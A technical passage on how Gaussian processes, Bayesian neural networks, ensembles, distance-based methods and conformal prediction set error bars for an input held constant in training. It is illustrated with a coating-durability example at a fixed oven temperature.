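This hyperprior is very wide, and its median is 5.8, twenty times its peak. With z as the input, the standard deviation at 160 °C is 1.00s if the lengthscale is at the peak but only 0.20s if it is at the median. An analyst who averages over all plausible lengthscales would give half the weight to error bars of 0.20s or less. This analyst and one who picks the most probable lengthscale would agree about the data and the hyperprior, and they would get similar answers about the additive if 200 coatings determine its lengthscale well.

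### What happens to a constant column

Analysts often rescale their inputs before fitting. BoTorch's guidance is to scale each input to run from 0 to 1, but its basic model does not do this automatically. If the analyst supplies the optimizer's search range, the scaling uses that range. The table below assumes two inputs, the default lengthscale of 0.29, and v = 0.01.

| Treatment of the temperature column | Offset δ at 160 °C | Standard deviation at 160 °C |
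|---|---|---|
| Dropped | none | 0.10s |
| 0–300 °C scaled to 0–1 | 0.033 | 0.15s |
| 100–200 °C scaled to 0–1 | 0.1 | 0.35s |
| Left in degrees | 10 | 1.00s |

Dropping the column is equivalent to using an infinitely long lengthscale here, just as it was equivalent to setting τ = 0 in the regression. In the middle rows, letting the optimizer search a wider range of temperatures surprisingly gives a *smaller* error bar at 160 °C, because ten degrees is then a smaller share of the range.

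Adding columns has a similar effect, since the default lengthscale grows with √D. If the laboratory records 18 more inputs and scales temperature from 100–200 °C, the standard deviation at 160 °C falls from 0.35s to 0.15s, with v unchanged. The default grows because typical distances between designs are larger with more inputs, and with a fixed lengthscale the surrogate would treat nearly all designs as unrelated. That matters for predicting across many inputs that vary, but it has no bearing on how much heat affects a coating.

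If the analyst does not supply a range, the software computes one from the data. A constant column has a range of zero, which can't be used as a divisor, so BoTorch leaves the column in its original units. It does the same when standardizing, which means dividing by the standard deviation. The general machine-learning library scikit-learn also uses a scaling factor of 1 for a column with zero variance. This approach is reasonable, but it makes the error bar depend on the unit of measurement.

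Suppose all 200 coatings were 50 micrometres thick, and the optimizer considers a thickness of 100 micrometres. If the laboratory recorded thickness in micrometres, the offset is 50, and with the default lengthscale the standard deviation is 1.00s. If it recorded thickness in metres, the offset is 0.00005 and the standard deviation is 0.10s, as though doubling the thickness could make no difference. BoTorch checks the scaling of inputs when it builds the model. That check should flag a column in which every value is 50, because 50 lies outside the range from 0 to 1. It is less likely to flag a column in which every value is 0.00005, which lies inside that range, even though the surrogate is overconfident when thickness is in metres.

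The amplitude s also has a default. BoTorch's basic model rescales the measured outcomes to have a standard deviation of 1, and its default kernel has no separate amplitude to fit, so s is in effect the standard deviation of the 200 measured durabilities. If that is 2 points, the epistemic error bar cannot exceed 2 points at any temperature, even one that would burn the coating. The model bases the size of possible temperature effects on how much durability varied among recipes and repeated trials at 150 °C.

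### Adding kernels instead of multiplying them

GPyTorch's *Basic Usage* describes combining kernels by addition or multiplication for expressivity, sample efficiency or scalability. The choice between adding and multiplying also determines what the surrogate predicts for untried input combinations along an unvaried direction.

An additive kernel assumes that f(u, z) = g(u) + h(z), so temperature shifts the durability of every recipe by the same amount. If one recipe beats another by 3 points at 150 °C, the surrogate predicts the same difference at 180 °C, with the same error bar on it. The product kernel allows the ranking of recipes to change with temperature, and far from 150 °C it predicts the same durability for all of them, with a wide error bar. An additive kernel could not produce the behavior of Anderson and Whitcomb's two preparations, which responded to heat in opposite ways. The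 data from the 200 coatings cannot determine which assumption is right.

Fitting can make the additive kernel worse. Let t be the prior standard deviation of h at any temperature. The coatings depend on h only through h(0), a constant shift that the overall average already accounts for. If the software fits that average too, using a positive t instead of zero lowers the log marginal likelihood by

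½ log(1 + t² 1ᵀK₀⁻¹1)

where K₀ is the covariance matrix without the temperature term and 1 is a column of ones. The best fit is t = 0, which removes temperature from the model as completely as deleting the column would. An analyst who sees this result could easily conclude that the data had ruled out a temperature effect.

The result comes from how the analyst wrote the model. If h instead describes the change relative to 150 °C, so that h(0) = 0 by definition, the likelihood does not depend on t. The software then leaves t at its starting value, as it did with ℓ.

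### The error bar far from the data

With the product kernel, the variance returns to its prior value far from the data. D'Angelo and Henning trace this to the squared-exponential kernel, which has the same prior variance everywhere and a covariance that fades with distance, so measurements reduce the variance only nearby. This behavior depends on the kernel, although people often treat it as a general virtue of Gaussian processes. A linear kernel in z instead gives the regression's error bar, which keeps growing.

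A periodic kernel can even bring the error bar back down. Suppose every coating hung in the oven at the same angle, but the optimizer may change that angle. With a period of 360 degrees, the correlation ρ returns to 1 after a full turn, so the standard deviation there is 0.1s again, which is correct because a full turn changes nothing. With a period of 90 degrees, the standard deviation would also be 0.1s after a quarter turn, even though that turn might expose the coating to a hotter wall. The laboratory's measurements would fit both periods equally well.

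D'Angelo and Henning compared a periodic kernel with a squared-exponential one on periodic data. The periodic kernel roughly halved the mean squared error on withheld data, from 0.029 to 0.014, and had the higher marginal likelihood, but its error bars did not show where the data were. D'Angelo and Henning argue that good prediction and high uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs can conflict, since any knowledge that extends a pattern beyond the data also narrows the error bar there. The input in their experiment varied enough for the data to support the periodic kernel, but in an unvaried direction that support would have to come from outside the data.

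Returning to the prior variance may still be a sensible default when an analyst knows little about a direction, but it leaves open what that variance should be. At 180 °C, lengthscales of 0.5 and 1 both gave a standard deviation of 1.00s, because far enough from the training data the standard deviation depends only on the amplitude s. The formula assumes that s is the same at every temperature.

This assumption does not hold for the kernels in Young's simulation of random curves. Multiplying f by a factor a(z) that equals 1 at z = 0 and may take any positive value elsewhere leaves the probability of the coatings at 150 °C unchanged, but multiplies the standard deviation at an offset δ by a(δ). With ℓ = 1, choosing a(1) = 10 raises the standard deviation at 160 °C from 0.80s to 8.0s. A chemist who expects reactions to become less predictable with heat might well want a factor that grows with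 temperature.

Young also tested whether going from 2 observations to 24 reduced the epistemic uncertainty at a point well outside the data. All ten tests showed a reduction when the two candidate kernels differed in amplitude everywhere, but none of ten did when the kernels differed in amplitude only outside the support. Data can therefore help determine an amplitude that applies everywhere, but the analyst has to assume that the amplitude at 150 °C also applies at 180 °C.

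## What neural networks report in an unvaried direction

In a Gaussian process, a setting called the lengthscale governs the error bar at an untried temperature. A neural network has no such setting, and the relevant weights are those that multiply the temperature input z in the first layer. Since z = 0 in all 200 rows, these weights have no effect on how well the network fits the coating data. The uncertainty at 180 °C therefore depends on whatever else influences them, such as a prior, their random starting values, or a penalty that shrinks them.

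### Bayesian networks draw the missing weights from the prior

A Bayesian neural network has a prior on every weight, usually an independent normal distribution with mean zero. It predicts by averaging over many networks drawn from the posterior. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is the most faithful practical way to draw them, but it is very slow. Most practitioners instead train one network to find the weights with the highest posterior density, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) solution. This amounts to ordinary training with a penalty on large weights.

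Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, set out to explain a surprising result. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, a carefully sampled Bayesian network was more than 5 percentage points more accurate than the MAP network. But on the most heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, its accuracy was only 44 percent, against 69 percent for MAP.

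Their explanation begins with MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images in which some pixels near the border are black (zero) in every image. Lemma 1 applies the general proof to a single first-layer weight attached to such a pixel. If the prior treats that weight as independent of the others, its posterior equals its prior, and MAP sets it to the value where the prior density peaks, which is normally zero. Proposition 2 extends this to combinations of inputs. If all training inputs satisfy the same linear equation, as the hardener and additive did, the matching combination of first-layer weights keeps its prior, and MAP sets that combination to zero.

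To test this, Izmailov and colleagues computed the principal components of the MNIST images, which are directions in pixel space ordered by how much the images vary along them. Along the components with almost no variation, the sampled first-layer weights had nearly the same spread as the prior, while the MAP weights were close to zero. When they added noise to the test images along the 50 components with the least variation, the Bayesian network performed much worse, while MAP was hardly affected. The two were about equally robust to noise along the 50 components with the most variation.

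A wider error bar alone would not lower accuracy. In the coating regression, positive and negative slopes cancel and leave the prediction unchanged, but in a network they do not. Many networks use the ReLU function, which passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose a hidden unit has the value 1 at 150 °C and its weight c on z has an N(0, 1) prior. At 180 °C, the unit receives 1 + 3c, which has mean 1 and standard deviation 3. The average after the ReLU is 1.76, and it is the same at 120 °C. If each increase of 1 in the unit's value adds 2 points of durability, the surrogate predicts a gain of 1.5 points whether the oven is 30 °C hotter or colder, with no evidence for either gain.

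The same effect reduces accuracy in image classification when noise makes a border pixel nonzero. With random noise added to MNIST, a fully connected network sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo had an accuracy of 43.2 percent, compared with 70.6 percent for MAP. Both exceeded 98 percent on clean digits.

The architecture also affects which directions are unvaried. A convolutional network slides a small filter over the whole image, so no weight belongs to any particular border pixel. Its unvaried directions are patterns that never occur in any small patch of a training image. The convolutional Bayesian network handled sideways shifts of a digit well, which produce patches like those in training, but random noise, which produces new kinds of patches, did much more harm.

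Small datasets leave more directions unvaried. With 50 training digits, the Bayesian network scored 53.4 percent on ordinary test digits and MAP scored 66.4 percent. With 1,000, both scored about 90 percent.

Mean-field variational inference, a popular shortcut, changes the result without fixing the problem. It approximates the posterior by a normal distribution in which all weights are independent. This approximation can match the prior exactly for a single constant column, but not for a combination of inputs, because the posterior then makes several weights depend on each other. For example, the hardener is h = u/2 in every row. Let b and c have N(0, 1) priors, let the noise have variance 1, and let the additive be standardized. After 200 coatings, the exact posterior gives the hardener effect c a standard deviation of 0.89, and it would stay there even with unlimited data. The mean-field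 approximation gives 0.14, and its value approaches zero as the number of coatings grows. In the MNIST noise test, mean-field inference scored 62.5 percent, much better than exact sampling. This robustness comes partly from overconfidence about such combinations.

### A prior that treats a constant input as irrelevant

Izmailov and colleagues proposed a remedy called the EmpCov prior, short for empirical covariance. It gives the first-layer weights of each hidden unit the distribution

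N(0, aΣ + εI)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, a is a scale and ε is a small positive constant. Along a direction in which the inputs vary widely, the weights may be large. Along an unvaried direction, Σ contributes nothing, and the prior variance is only ε.

This improved accuracy on most of the tests with corrupted images. For example, a convolutional network's accuracy on noisy MNIST digits rose from 32.7 to 58.3 percent. EmpCov also had the best calibration of the Bayesian variants compared on CIFAR-10, meaning that its confidence most closely matched how often it was right. The prior suits these corruptions because speckles on a photograph do not change what object it shows.

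The same prior shrinks the error bar on temperature in the coatings example. In a linear surrogate with ε = 0.0001, temperature contributes a standard deviation of 0.03 at 180 °C, compared with 3 under a prior with τ = 1. Using this prior amounts to taking the laboratory's decision to hold the oven at 150 °C as evidence that temperature hardly matters. The opposite may be true. Experimenters often hold a factor constant because they expect it to have a large effect.

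EmpCov also gives the most freedom to whatever varied most in training, whether or not it is relevant. In one experiment, Izmailov and colleagues added ten pixels to each training digit that revealed its label, then removed them at test time. The fully connected network scored 87.0 percent with EmpCov and 90.8 percent with the ordinary prior.

### What later work on Bayesian networks added

D'Angelo and Henning comment that priors of this kind have to encode how to generalize to unfamiliar inputs, because there "the data cannot speak for themselves". They also show that the error bar depends on the architecture. A very wide Bayesian network behaves like a Gaussian process whose kernel depends on the activation function, the rule each hidden unit applies to its input. With ReLU, the prior variance grows with the size of the input, so the error bar keeps widening as the oven gets hotter, as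 it did in the linear regression. With a cosine activation, the kernel resembles the squared-exponential one, and the error bar levels off. Networks of moderate width showed similar patterns. In another example, the same network fitted the data well under two different weight priors, but its error bars away from the data were very different.

Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, start from the case of an input variable that stayed constant in training. They propose a prior that depends on the test input, so an unusual input can widen the error bar before anyone measures its outcome.

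Suppose the laboratory records only whether each coating passes a durability test, and uses a logistic model in which the log odds of passing are m + b u + c z. Slavutsky and Blei's prior has a factor p(1 − p) for each training input and for the new input, where p is the predicted chance of passing. The likelihood and the factors for the 200 training coatings do not involve c, so only the new coating's factor does. If nothing else restricts c, integrating over it gives a uniform distribution between 0 and 1 for the chance of passing at 180 °C, whatever happened at 150 °C.

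The calculation gives the same uniform distribution at 151 °C as at 180 °C, because c can be as large as necessary to make one degree matter. Complete ignorance may be a reasonable starting point for 180 °C, but if 88 percent of coatings pass at 150 °C, the surrogate drops to even odds just one degree away. To avoid this, a chemist would have to limit c, and the data could not supply that limit. The working version of the method approximates the posterior, so its numbers would differ from these.

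That working version uses a second neural network to turn each new input into an approximate posterior, and trains this network on shifts simulated by resampling the original data. Every resample of the 200 coatings has z = 0, so the second network gets no training on varying temperatures either. Slavutsky and Blei's main guarantee about resampling assumes that the new inputs lie inside the support of the training data. Their method was more accurate than several rivals, but the image tests were easier than the constant-input case in one respect, because a tenth of the training images already came from the group that dominated the test set.

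### Ensembles report their starting weights

An ensemble estimates epistemic uncertainty as the disagreement among several separately trained models. The models usually share an architecture and a dataset but differ in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. Young derives exactly what this disagreement measures in a linear model.

Let each row of X hold one training input, and let the model predict xᵀw for an input x. Training reduces the squared error ½‖Xw − y‖², whose gradient is

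Xᵀ(Xw − y)

This gradient is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so each step adds to w a vector in their span, which is the set of all their weighted sums. The part of w perpendicular to that span never changes.

Let P be the matrix that keeps only the perpendicular part of a vector. If there are more weights than training examples and the measurements contain no noise, a member that starts at w₀ ends at

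w = Pw₀ + Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y

The second term is the same for all members. Only the first differs, and it is left over from the random start. If the starting weights are independent with mean zero and standard deviation α, the variance of the members' predictions at x is

α²‖Px‖²

This is α² times the squared length of the part of x outside the span of the data. The measured outcomes y do not appear in it.

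With an N(0, τ²) prior on each weight, the Bayesian posterior variance in the same problem is τ²‖Px‖². The ensemble's variance is therefore wrong by a factor of (α/τ)², which can be arbitrarily large or small. Young checked the formula on a problem with 60 weights and 20 training examples, using ensembles of 256 members and eleven values of α from about 0.03 to 10. The median relative error was 1.9 percent. The ensemble matched the Bayesian answer only where α equaled τ.

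The argument about the gradient still applies to the coating regression, even though it has more rows than weights and its measurements are noisy. All ensemble members reach the same least-squares fit for the additive, but each keeps its own starting slope for temperature. At 180 °C their predictions have a standard deviation of 3α. At 150 °C their predictions are identical, although 200 coatings leave a real uncertainty of about 0.07. Jiménez and colleagues found a milder version of the error at 150 °C in neural networks trained on a taxi dataset. The ensemble captured the randomness of training well, but largely missed how much the predictions would have changed with a different sample of data.

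Programmers rarely choose α with the unvaried inputs in mind. By default, PyTorch draws the starting weights for a layer with k inputs uniformly between −1/√k and 1/√k. For a linear model of u and z, this gives a disagreement of 1.2 points at 180 °C. If the laboratory records 18 more inputs, the disagreement falls to 0.39 points, although this adds no information about the effect of temperature.

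In a deep network, the gradient for each first-layer weight on z contains a factor of z, so these weights also keep their starting values. The later layers determine how strongly these weights affect the prediction. Izmailov and colleagues varied the scale of the starting weights from 0.001 to 1 on MNIST, with no penalty on large weights. Smaller starting weights gave better accuracy under most corruptions, as one would expect if corrupted images activate weights that training did not change.

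Resampling the data for each ensemble member (the bootstrap) does not help, because every resample of the coatings has the same constant temperature.

### When the members all agree

Young also describes a setting in which disagreement vanishes. If training has a single best solution and every member approaches it, the members converge on the same prediction, however uncertain that prediction should be.

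The experiment used the coin example with 10 percent label noise, where the true epistemic uncertainty about the label at X = 1 is 0.368. Each ensemble had eight small networks, trained to predict a label at X = 1 from 12 random bits that stood in for a dataset collected at X = 0. Young flipped the hidden coin J again for every training example. The ensembles' average estimate of epistemic uncertainty was 0.231 after 10 training steps and 0.00035 after 30,000.

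The estimate is the entropy of the members' average prediction minus the average of their separate entropies. In an ensemble drawn from the true posterior, half the members would predict a 10 percent chance that the label is 1 and half would predict 90 percent, which gives the correct value, 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. But predicting 50 percent minimizes expected loss when J is unknown, so all eight members learned to do that. Their total uncertainty was right, but because they agreed, all of it was counted as noise. Someone using the estimate to decide whether a measurement at X = 1 is worth making would wrongly conclude that it would reveal nothing.

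The networks in this experiment were trained on many labels at X = 1, each from a different imaginary world, so the result does not show what happens to an ordinary ensemble trained on one dataset. In the coating example, this would mean training on thousands of simulated laboratories, with heat helping in half of them and harming in the rest. Some recent predictors are trained this way, and the result applies directly to them. For an ensemble fitted once to 200 real coatings, Young considers the formula with α the closer description.

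Such an ensemble can still reach near-perfect agreement through *weight decay*, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Along a varied direction, the data push back. Along an unvaried one, nothing does. With learning rate η and decay strength λ, the temperature slope after t steps is

c(t) = (1 − ηλ)ᵗ c(0)

If α = 1, the members initially disagree by 3 points at 180 °C. If ηλ is 0.0001, then 50,000 steps reduce the disagreement to 0.02 points. If ηλ is 0.00001 and training stops after 10,000 steps, the disagreement is still 2.7 points. Both ensembles could fit the coatings equally well.

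The members may also all predict a temperature effect that the data don't support. Suppose the temperature is 150 °C in every row and the average durability is 20. Weight decay favors the smallest weights that fit. If it applies to the intercept too, every member attributes nearly all of the 20 points to temperature, at 0.133 points per degree, and predicts a durability of 24 at 180 °C. If the software exempts the intercept from decay, every member predicts 20. Centering the temperature column at zero also prevents the unsupported effect, but the ensemble remains just as overconfident.

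*Monte Carlo dropout* has similar weaknesses. It trains one network, makes many predictions with randomly chosen hidden units switched off, and uses the spread of those predictions as the uncertainty. If weight decay has removed the weights on z, none of the predictions depend on temperature. Without decay, the predictions all use the same leftover random weights on z, so their spread depends on that one random draw and on the dropout rate.

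Tests on larger networks suggest that ensemble members often disagree too little. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026), ensemble members barely disagreed on graph-structured data, even on shifted inputs where their errors grew. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) trained surrogates for car aerodynamics on one body style and tested them on others. For estate cars, the typical pressure error of a five-member ensemble was 35 percent higher than for the training style, but the disagreement among its members was only 11 percent higher.

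Body shape varied among the training cars, so these results concern less extreme shifts than one in an unvaried direction. The surrogates also received the speed and density of the air as inputs, but both were the same in every simulation, including those of the test cars. Even good error bars on new body styles would therefore not show whether the error bars are reliable at a higher speed.

### Putting a chosen prior back

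Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, identified the underlying gap in bootstrap ensembles, which have no source of uncertainty other than the observed data. Their remedy gives each member a second network with random weights that training never changes. The member's prediction is the sum of the two:

prediction of member k = fₖ(x) + pₖ(x)

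Here fₖ is the trained network and pₖ is the fixed random one. During training, fₖ learns to cancel pₖ's errors along directions in which the data vary, but it receives no signal to do so along an unvaried direction.

In the linear coating surrogate, let the temperature slopes of the fixed functions have standard deviation τ. If weight decay brings the learned slopes to zero, each member has only the slope of its own fixed function. The standard deviation of the members' predictions at 180 °C is then 3τ, which equals the Bayesian error bar from the regression. Without weight decay, the learned slopes would keep their starting values, which have standard deviation α, and the standard deviation of the predictions would be 3√(τ² + α²).

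Osband and colleagues proved that the approach is efficient for linear models and showed that it scales to large problems in which an agent learns by trial and error. It clearly improves an ensemble whose members would otherwise not disagree about temperature, and it expresses the assumption as a number that people can question. But someone still has to choose τ, and the approach doesn't ensure that the choice is correct. In a deep network, they also have to choose the architecture of the random functions, which determines whether the disagreement keeps growing with temperature or levels off.

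### Distance inside the network

A third family of methods uses a single network and measures how far a new input is from the training data. Distance between raw inputs works poorly for images, where a one-pixel shift changes thousands of values without changing what the image shows. So these methods measure distance between *features*, the numbers the network computes in its last hidden layer. The spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) puts an approximate Gaussian process on top of the features. Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) estimates how densely the training examples fill the feature space around a new input.

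Both fail if the network gives an unfamiliar input the same features as a familiar one. *Energy-based Epistemic Uncertainty for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) calls this *feature collapse* and notes that density-based estimators then wrongly give unfamiliar inputs high confidence. An input that never varied in training is especially prone to feature collapse. If weight decay has removed the first-layer weights on z, a coating cured at 180 °C has the same features as one cured at 150 °C. The distance between them is zero, so a Gaussian process on the features gives both the same error bar.

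Tangsali and colleagues tested a method of this type on their cars, and the results suggest the same risk. On notchbacks, which resemble the fastbacks used in training, its typical pressure error was 4.5 percent higher than on fastbacks, but the part of its error bar that depends on feature distance was 2.3 percent smaller.

The usual protection is *spectral normalization*, which rescales a weight matrix during training to keep its spectral norm below a limit. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) defines the spectral norm as the matrix's largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector.

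A limit on stretching does not by itself prevent collapse, because a matrix that sends z to zero satisfies it. The protection comes from combining the limit with *residual layers*, which add their output to their input, so that h(x) = x + g(x). If g can stretch distances by at most a factor κ, and κ is below 1, then for any two inputs

(1 − κ)‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + κ)‖x − x′‖

The left side holds because g can cancel at most a fraction κ of the difference between x and x′, so two different inputs can never have the same features. *Multi-Label Out-of-Distribution Detection with Spectral Normalized Joint Energy* (2024) gives the matching bounds for a deep network, where the two factors are raised to a power that grows with the number of layers. With ten residual layers and κ = 0.5, the network may shrink a distance to a thousandth of its original size or stretch it 58-fold. The guarantee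 rules out exact collapse but barely constrains the distance at 180 °C.

Even if the residual layers have learned to ignore temperature, the added input still carries z through to the features unchanged, so a coating at 180 °C is at a distance of 3 from the same recipe at 150 °C. Suppose the Gaussian process uses one lengthscale for all the features, and fitting the additive data gives a lengthscale of 3. If 1 percent of the prior variance remains at 150 °C, the Gaussian process formula gives these standard deviations at 180 °C, where s is again the prior standard deviation.

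| Temperature column | Feature distance at 180 °C | Standard deviation at 180 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Network ignores it completely | 0 | 0.10s |
| In hundreds of degrees from 150 °C | 0.3 | 0.14s |
| In tens of degrees from 150 °C | 3 | 0.80s |
| In single degrees from 150 °C | 30 | 1.00s |

The lengthscale reflects how quickly durability changes with the additive, but the surrogate also applies it to temperature, with the scaling set by the choice of units. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) requires distances between features to track *semantic* distances between inputs, meaning differences that matter for the task. The data contain some evidence about which differences matter for an input that varied, but the oven temperature never did, so a person has to decide how many points of additive are equivalent to ten degrees.

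Strengthening the guarantee changes the error bars even if the data stay the same. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) builds in a limit on how much the network can shrink distances between inputs. Adding this limit to an earlier feature-distance method made the region where the model was confident smaller around the same training points. The limit is useful protection against collapse, but the size of the confident region depends on the limit chosen.

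Even a faithful measure of distance from the training data does not show how much an input matters. Slavutsky and Blei give the example of a yes-or-no outcome where the probability of "yes" rises with a single input. If the training data cluster where the answer switches from no to yes, predictions far away can still be good, because the answer there is clear. If the training data lie only at the two extremes, the model's estimate of where the switch occurs is a guess.

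Their simulations also compared two distance-based methods, both trained on inputs from 0 to 0.5 and tested on inputs up to 1. SNGP gave error bars that were much too wide, while DUE, which combines deep kernel learning with a distance-preserving network, gave error bars that were too narrow at the larger inputs. The input varied during training in these simulations, so the data offered at least some guidance.

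The table compares each estimator with a chemist whose prior for the effect of temperature rests on sound knowledge.

| Estimator | What sets its uncertainty in an unvaried direction | Which way it errs |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network with independent normal priors | Prior variance of the first-layer weights, and the activation function | Either way; the prediction can shift too |
| Mean-field approximation | The prior for a single constant column; the assumed independence of weights for a combination of inputs | Either way for a single column; usually too narrow for a combination |
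| Bayesian network with the EmpCov prior | The small constant ε | Too narrow if the input matters |
| Slavutsky and Blei's prior, applied exactly | The formula for the prior at the new input | Too wide just outside the support |
| Ensemble without weight decay | Scale of the random starting weights | Either way |
| Ensemble with weight decay | Strength of the decay and length of training | Too narrow after long training |
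| Ensemble trained on many simulated tasks | Convergence of all members to one best prediction | Disagreement too small, though total uncertainty can be right |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Dropout rate and leftover starting weights | Too narrow after weight decay; otherwise either way |
| Ensemble with randomized prior functions | Scale and architecture of the fixed random networks | Either way, depending on the chosen prior |
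| Feature distance (SNGP, DDU) | How far the network moves the features, which depends on architecture and units | Too narrow under feature collapse; otherwise either way |

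## What calibration tests, novelty detectors and outside knowledge can add

After fitting a surrogate, a laboratory can compare the surrogate's error bars with withheld measurements, flag designs unlike any it has made, or bring in knowledge from outside the dataset. All three are useful, but only outside knowledge gives a reason to prefer one size of error bar at 180 °C over another, and it relies on an assumption that the laboratory cannot test with its 200 coatings.

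### Testing on withheld coatings

Suppose the laboratory fits its surrogate to 150 coatings, withholds the other 50, and counts how many of those fall inside the surrogate's 95 percent intervals. This is a good test of the error bar at 150 °C, but not at 180 °C. Two possible worlds could differ only in the effect of heat, which does nothing in one and adds five points of durability per ten degrees in the other. The 200 coatings have the same probability in both worlds, so if the surrogate passes a test based on them 95 percent of the time in the first world, it also passes 95 percent of the time in the second. The same is true of cross-validation, calibration plots and any other test based on these data.

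One of the two laboratories expected a ten-degree increase in curing temperature to change durability by about 0.1 points, and the other expected a change of about 10 points. With a noise standard deviation of 1, their surrogates pass the test on withheld coatings equally well. At 180 °C, the first laboratory's surrogate gives a 95 percent interval of ±2.05 points, and the second's gives ±59. If a ten-degree increase actually adds one point, the narrow interval will contain only about 17 percent of new coatings cured at 180 °C, and the wide one will contain practically all of them.

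Recalibration doesn't close this gap. If the withheld coatings show that the intervals are too narrow by a fifth, the laboratory can multiply them all by 1.25. The intervals at 180 °C become ±2.6 and ±74, and the ratio between them stays the same.

*JUCAL* describes a more flexible method for ensembles of classifiers. It fits two constants on withheld data, one mainly for noise and one that multiplies each member's distance from the average member. Suppose the laboratory records only whether each coating passes a durability test. If the members disagree half as much as they should at 150 °C, fitting the constants on the withheld coatings will tend to double the disagreement. This also doubles the disagreement in the members' raw scores at 180 °C, whether the random starting weights had made it tiny or enormous. If the members agree exactly at 150 °C, the second constant has no effect on the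 withheld coatings, and the basic algorithm keeps the first value it tried.

The data can also affect the error bar at 180 °C for reasons unrelated to heat. Jiménez and colleagues show that when regularization prevents a network from fitting part of a curve, the network's noise estimate includes the resulting error. A surrogate that fits the additive's effect badly may therefore report wider intervals at every temperature, and an analyst could mistake the wider interval at 180 °C for uncertainty about the effect of oven temperature.

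Even where test data exist, calibration tests can't show whether a prediction of 50 percent reflects noise or ignorance, because they only compare predicted probabilities with outcomes. In Young's coin example, a surrogate that always predicts 50 percent at X = 1 would pass a calibration test that included labels there, since its prediction matches the frequency of outcomes over many flips of the hidden coin. The 50 percent reflects ignorance in this case, and Young concludes that no recalibration can remove this kind of uncertainty.

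### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction appears to offer more, because its guarantee holds even if the surrogate is wrong. In the simplest version, the laboratory sets aside 50 coatings and computes the surrogate's absolute error on each. The 95 percent interval for a new coating is the prediction plus or minus the 49th smallest error. If the new coating and the 50 are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the interval contains the new coating's durability at least 95 percent of the time.

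A coating that an optimizer chooses to bake at 180 °C is not exchangeable with coatings baked at 150 °C. With a noise standard deviation of 1, the interval is about ±2.1 points at any temperature. If the surrogate predicts no effect of heat but every ten degrees adds one point, its predictions at 180 °C are three points too low on average, and the interval contains only about one new coating in six. A refinement divides each error by the surrogate's standard deviation, so that the interval widens where the surrogate is less certain. At 180 °C, the refined interval is calculated by multiplying a number learned at 150 °C by a standard deviation that came from the prior.

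Weighted conformal prediction is meant for new inputs with a different distribution. Each calibration coating gets a weight w(x), the density of the new inputs at x divided by the density of the calibration inputs there. *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) sets out the steps. The method takes a weighted quantile of the calibration errors and counts the new point as one more error of infinite size. For a 95 percent interval, the result is infinite whenever

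Σ w(Xᵢ) / (Σ w(Xᵢ) + w(x)) < 0.95

where the sums run over the calibration coatings. With 50 calibration coatings of equal weight, this happens once the new point has more than 2.6 times the weight of each of them. A moderate shift toward more additive can therefore still give a finite interval.

At 180 °C, the calibration density is zero, so the ratio does not exist. The coverage theorem in *KMM-CP* (2026) excludes this case by requiring that any set of inputs with zero probability in calibration also have zero probability in use. If all the new coatings come from a 180 °C oven, the old ones have weight zero, and the method returns the interval from minus infinity to infinity. That interval is correct, but the method would return the same one at 151 °C. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) states the limit: "Regions outside calibration support cannot be empirically corrected by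 reweighting."

In practice, software estimates the ratio, often by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. Temperature separates the two groups perfectly, so the classifier's odds would grow without limit if large coefficients were not penalized. The strength of that penalty then partly determines whether the laboratory gets an infinite or a finite interval. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) reports that the weighted method can fail badly when the ratio is unbounded or has to be learned, and it proposes capping the weights and aiming for slightly higher coverage. The higher target can compensate if the affected region holds a few percent of the new inputs, but not if it holds all of them, as it does here.

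Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, tested 12 methods for producing nominal 95 percent intervals on seven engineering datasets. On test data from the same range as the training data, the conformal methods' intervals covered at least 94.6 percent of points on every dataset. The hardest tests involved predictions such as the strength of concrete older than any in the training data, or the output of a power plant in hotter weather. On these tests, the average coverage of the 11 methods that always return a finite interval was between 40 and 75 percent. The remaining method, weighted conformal, returned an infinite interval for 98 percent of the points in the five datasets that required extrapolation. Its finite intervals for a few concrete samples covered only 67 percent of them.

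Lawal and colleagues also checked whether tuning on the training range helps outside it. Gains from tuning predicted improvement on familiar data and under mild shifts, but had almost no relation to improvement on the hardest tests (rank correlation 0.04). Choosing a Gaussian process kernel by its performance on the training range changed coverage on those tests by up to 47 percentage points, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. In all five extrapolation datasets, the shifted input had varied during training. The benchmark doesn't test the harder case of an input that stayed constant, because Lawal and colleagues removed the two constant columns in the ship dataset.

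### Flagging an unfamiliar input

The recorded inputs show that z was zero in all 200 coatings, so software can flag a proposal to cure at 180 °C as new. They are also evidence that the old process rarely departs from 150 °C. If it did so in more than 1.5 percent of coatings, the probability of seeing no departures in 200 would be below 5 percent.

A flag of this kind is valuable because an engineer who gets it can stop and ask a chemist. It also takes little work to produce. The mlnext software library, for example, has a tool that deletes constant columns and warns the user if one later takes a different value.

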